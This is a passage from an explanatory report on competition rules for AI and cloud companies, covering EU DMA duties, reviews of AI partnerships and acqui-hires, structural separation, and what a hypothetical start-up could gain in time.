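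Emergency orders like Italy's are probably the quickest of these tools, because an authority can act before it has proved its case. They suit markets where a small company could fail during a long investigation. But if the authority is wrong, the company subject to the order could lose money before a court cancels it.

Meta's fee of about 5 to 13 cents per message, depending on the country, limited what rivals gained. If a user received 20 replies a day, the start-up would owe Meta roughly €30 to €80 a month for that person, which is more than most people pay for a chatbot. A duty to provide access therefore needs a rule about price, like the one in the search data order.

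### Reviewing mergers and partnerships

Competition authorities can block a merger or go to court to undo it later. The large cloud companies have mostly formed partnerships with AI developers instead of buying them. In January 2025 the FTC's staff published a report on OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google.

The staff found that the cloud companies had received a share of revenue, commitments to spend on their clouds, various rights to be consulted and sometimes exclusive rights. Some could also see confidential technical and business information. The staff warned that such terms could make it expensive for a developer to change clouds and could leave other start-ups short of computing power. The report was a study and imposed no obligations.

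British regulators went further but still changed little. In March 2025, after more than a year, the Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not count as a merger, because Microsoft lacked control of OpenAI. OpenAI later gained more freedom through negotiation, using bargaining power that a small start-up lacks. Microsoft gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's cloud business first, and soon afterwards, in November 2025, OpenAI signed a $38 billion cloud deal with Amazon.

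Companies can also get most of what they want from a rival without buying it. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI developer Inflection and paid about $650 million, largely to license its models. Britain's competition authority approved the deal but treated it as a merger, which established that hiring a whole team can count as one.

Suppose Microsoft offered the Lisbon start-up €20 million for a small stake and a promise to use only Azure. The deal would be too small for most merger laws to cover. The DMA requires gatekeepers to tell the Commission about every technology company they plan to take over, but this duty doesn't apply to small stakes and doesn't give the Commission power to block a deal. Strict review could even hurt the start-up, because investors often hope to profit by selling to a larger company.

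### Separating cloud computing from AI models

A separation law would go furthest. Google, for example, would have to sell either its cloud or its Gemini models. No government has required this, so nobody knows how well it would work.

The United States once imposed a similar restriction on railroads, some of which owned coal mines and could treat their own coal better than their competitors'. In 1906 Congress barred railroads from carrying across state lines most goods they had produced. But in 1909 the Supreme Court allowed them to keep carrying coal from companies in which they merely held shares. A law for AI would therefore have to specify how large a stake a cloud company could hold in a developer such as Anthropic.

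Breakups are also slow. The US government sued the telephone company AT&T in 1974, and the company split up in 1984. In theory, the EU could move faster, because the DMA allows structural remedies against a gatekeeper that systematically breaks the rules. The Commission can open an investigation into systematic breaches after three breach decisions in eight years, and Google has two. The Commission would also have to show that the remedy was proportionate and necessary, and Google would surely sue.

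In *Taming the Hyperscalers*, written for the Open Markets Institute, Von Thun and Colville mainly emphasize rigorous enforcement of existing laws. This seems sensible for the next few years, since a separation law could take a decade to carry out even if it passed tomorrow.

### What reaches the start-up in time

| Date | What the start-up could get | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Access to WhatsApp | The fee per message is too high |
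| January 2027 | Google's search data in Europe | It fails or cannot afford the audit, or a court suspends the order |
| January 2027 | No fees for switching clouds | Its software depends on Amazon's tools |
| June 2027 | Portable data and easier switching on AWS and Azure | The duties fit cloud computing poorly |
| July 2027 | Equal access to Android | Its money has run out |
| No date | A cloud company with no AI models of its own | No government has adopted the idea |

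The start-up would run out of money about three weeks after the cloud deadline and before Android opens. It would have the search data for at most six months. Unless investors gave it more money, the DMA would come too late to save it. Investors may be more willing to fund it if they trust the dates, so a gatekeeper can benefit from an appeal that postpones a duty, even if it eventually loses the appeal.

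A similar company founded in July 2027 would have most of these rights from its first day. The duties therefore do more to make the market easier to enter than to rescue particular companies. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) makes this case for sharing the search data, which it expects to lower the barriers created by Google's size. But the duties would not give either company cheaper chips or the billions of dollars needed to train a frontier model.

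### Delayed products and the race

Some companies respond to the rules by launching products later in Europe. Apple blamed the DMA when it held back its AI features for iPhones, which reached American users in October 2024 and most Europeans about five months later. Meta's social network Threads also came to the EU five months late, in December 2023. Europeans went without some useful products for a while, but the companies chose the delay, and a gatekeeper that wants weaker rules has a reason to make them look harmful.

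These delays do little for safety. Apple's features were not dangerous frontier models, and nobody used the five months to test them on the public's behalf. None of the duties limits how fast a company may train its models, and if they bring in more competitors, developers may hurry more.

These duties would probably have little effect on the race with China. Making Android work with rival assistants takes Google engineers away from building Gemini, but Alphabet can afford to hire more. Shared data could also reach a company that a hostile government controls. The American ruling excludes competitors that pose a risk to national security. The European order lets Google assess each recipient's security risk, which gives Google some influence over who may compete with it.

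The more immediate international problem is that the duties fall mostly on American companies, and Trump has threatened to retaliate. The Irish Times' *EU fines Google €890m in test of Donald Trump’s threats* (2026) treats the July fines as a test of those threats. The Commission imposed the fines and designated AWS and Azure five months later, but it may have chosen smaller fines than it would have without the threats.

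### Which duties limit political power

Most of these duties limit only market power. Sharing search data may win customers for DuckDuckGo, but Google can still lobby as much as before. None of the duties restricts campaign donations or limits what a company may sell to an army. Merger review can prevent a company from becoming more powerful, but authorities judge a merger by its effect on competition, not on elections.

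Limits on combining data affect political power, because a company that cannot merge data on someone's messages, purchases and movements has a less complete profile to exploit or hand over to a government. Giving rival AI assistants access to Android and WhatsApp could also help, because people who ask AI about elections are safer with several assistants to choose from than with only the one that came with their phone.

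Cloud portability may matter most because, as Tech Policy Press warns, cloud providers could cut off dissidents or anyone else they choose. In December 2010, WikiLeaks had just begun publishing secret American diplomatic cables when Amazon stopped hosting it, a day after a Senate committee's staff asked about the hosting. Amazon said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service and denied that the government's questions were the reason. WikiLeaks was back online within hours because it could move to servers in Europe.

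A ministry that depends on Azure could not move nearly so fast. Kirkwood recounts that a Microsoft outage from November 12 to 14, 2026, disrupted government services, hospitals, schools and police forces. If the new duties made it practical for such customers to leave, Microsoft would have less power over their governments. But those customers would still need another provider, and European companies provide only about 15 percent of Europe's cloud computing.
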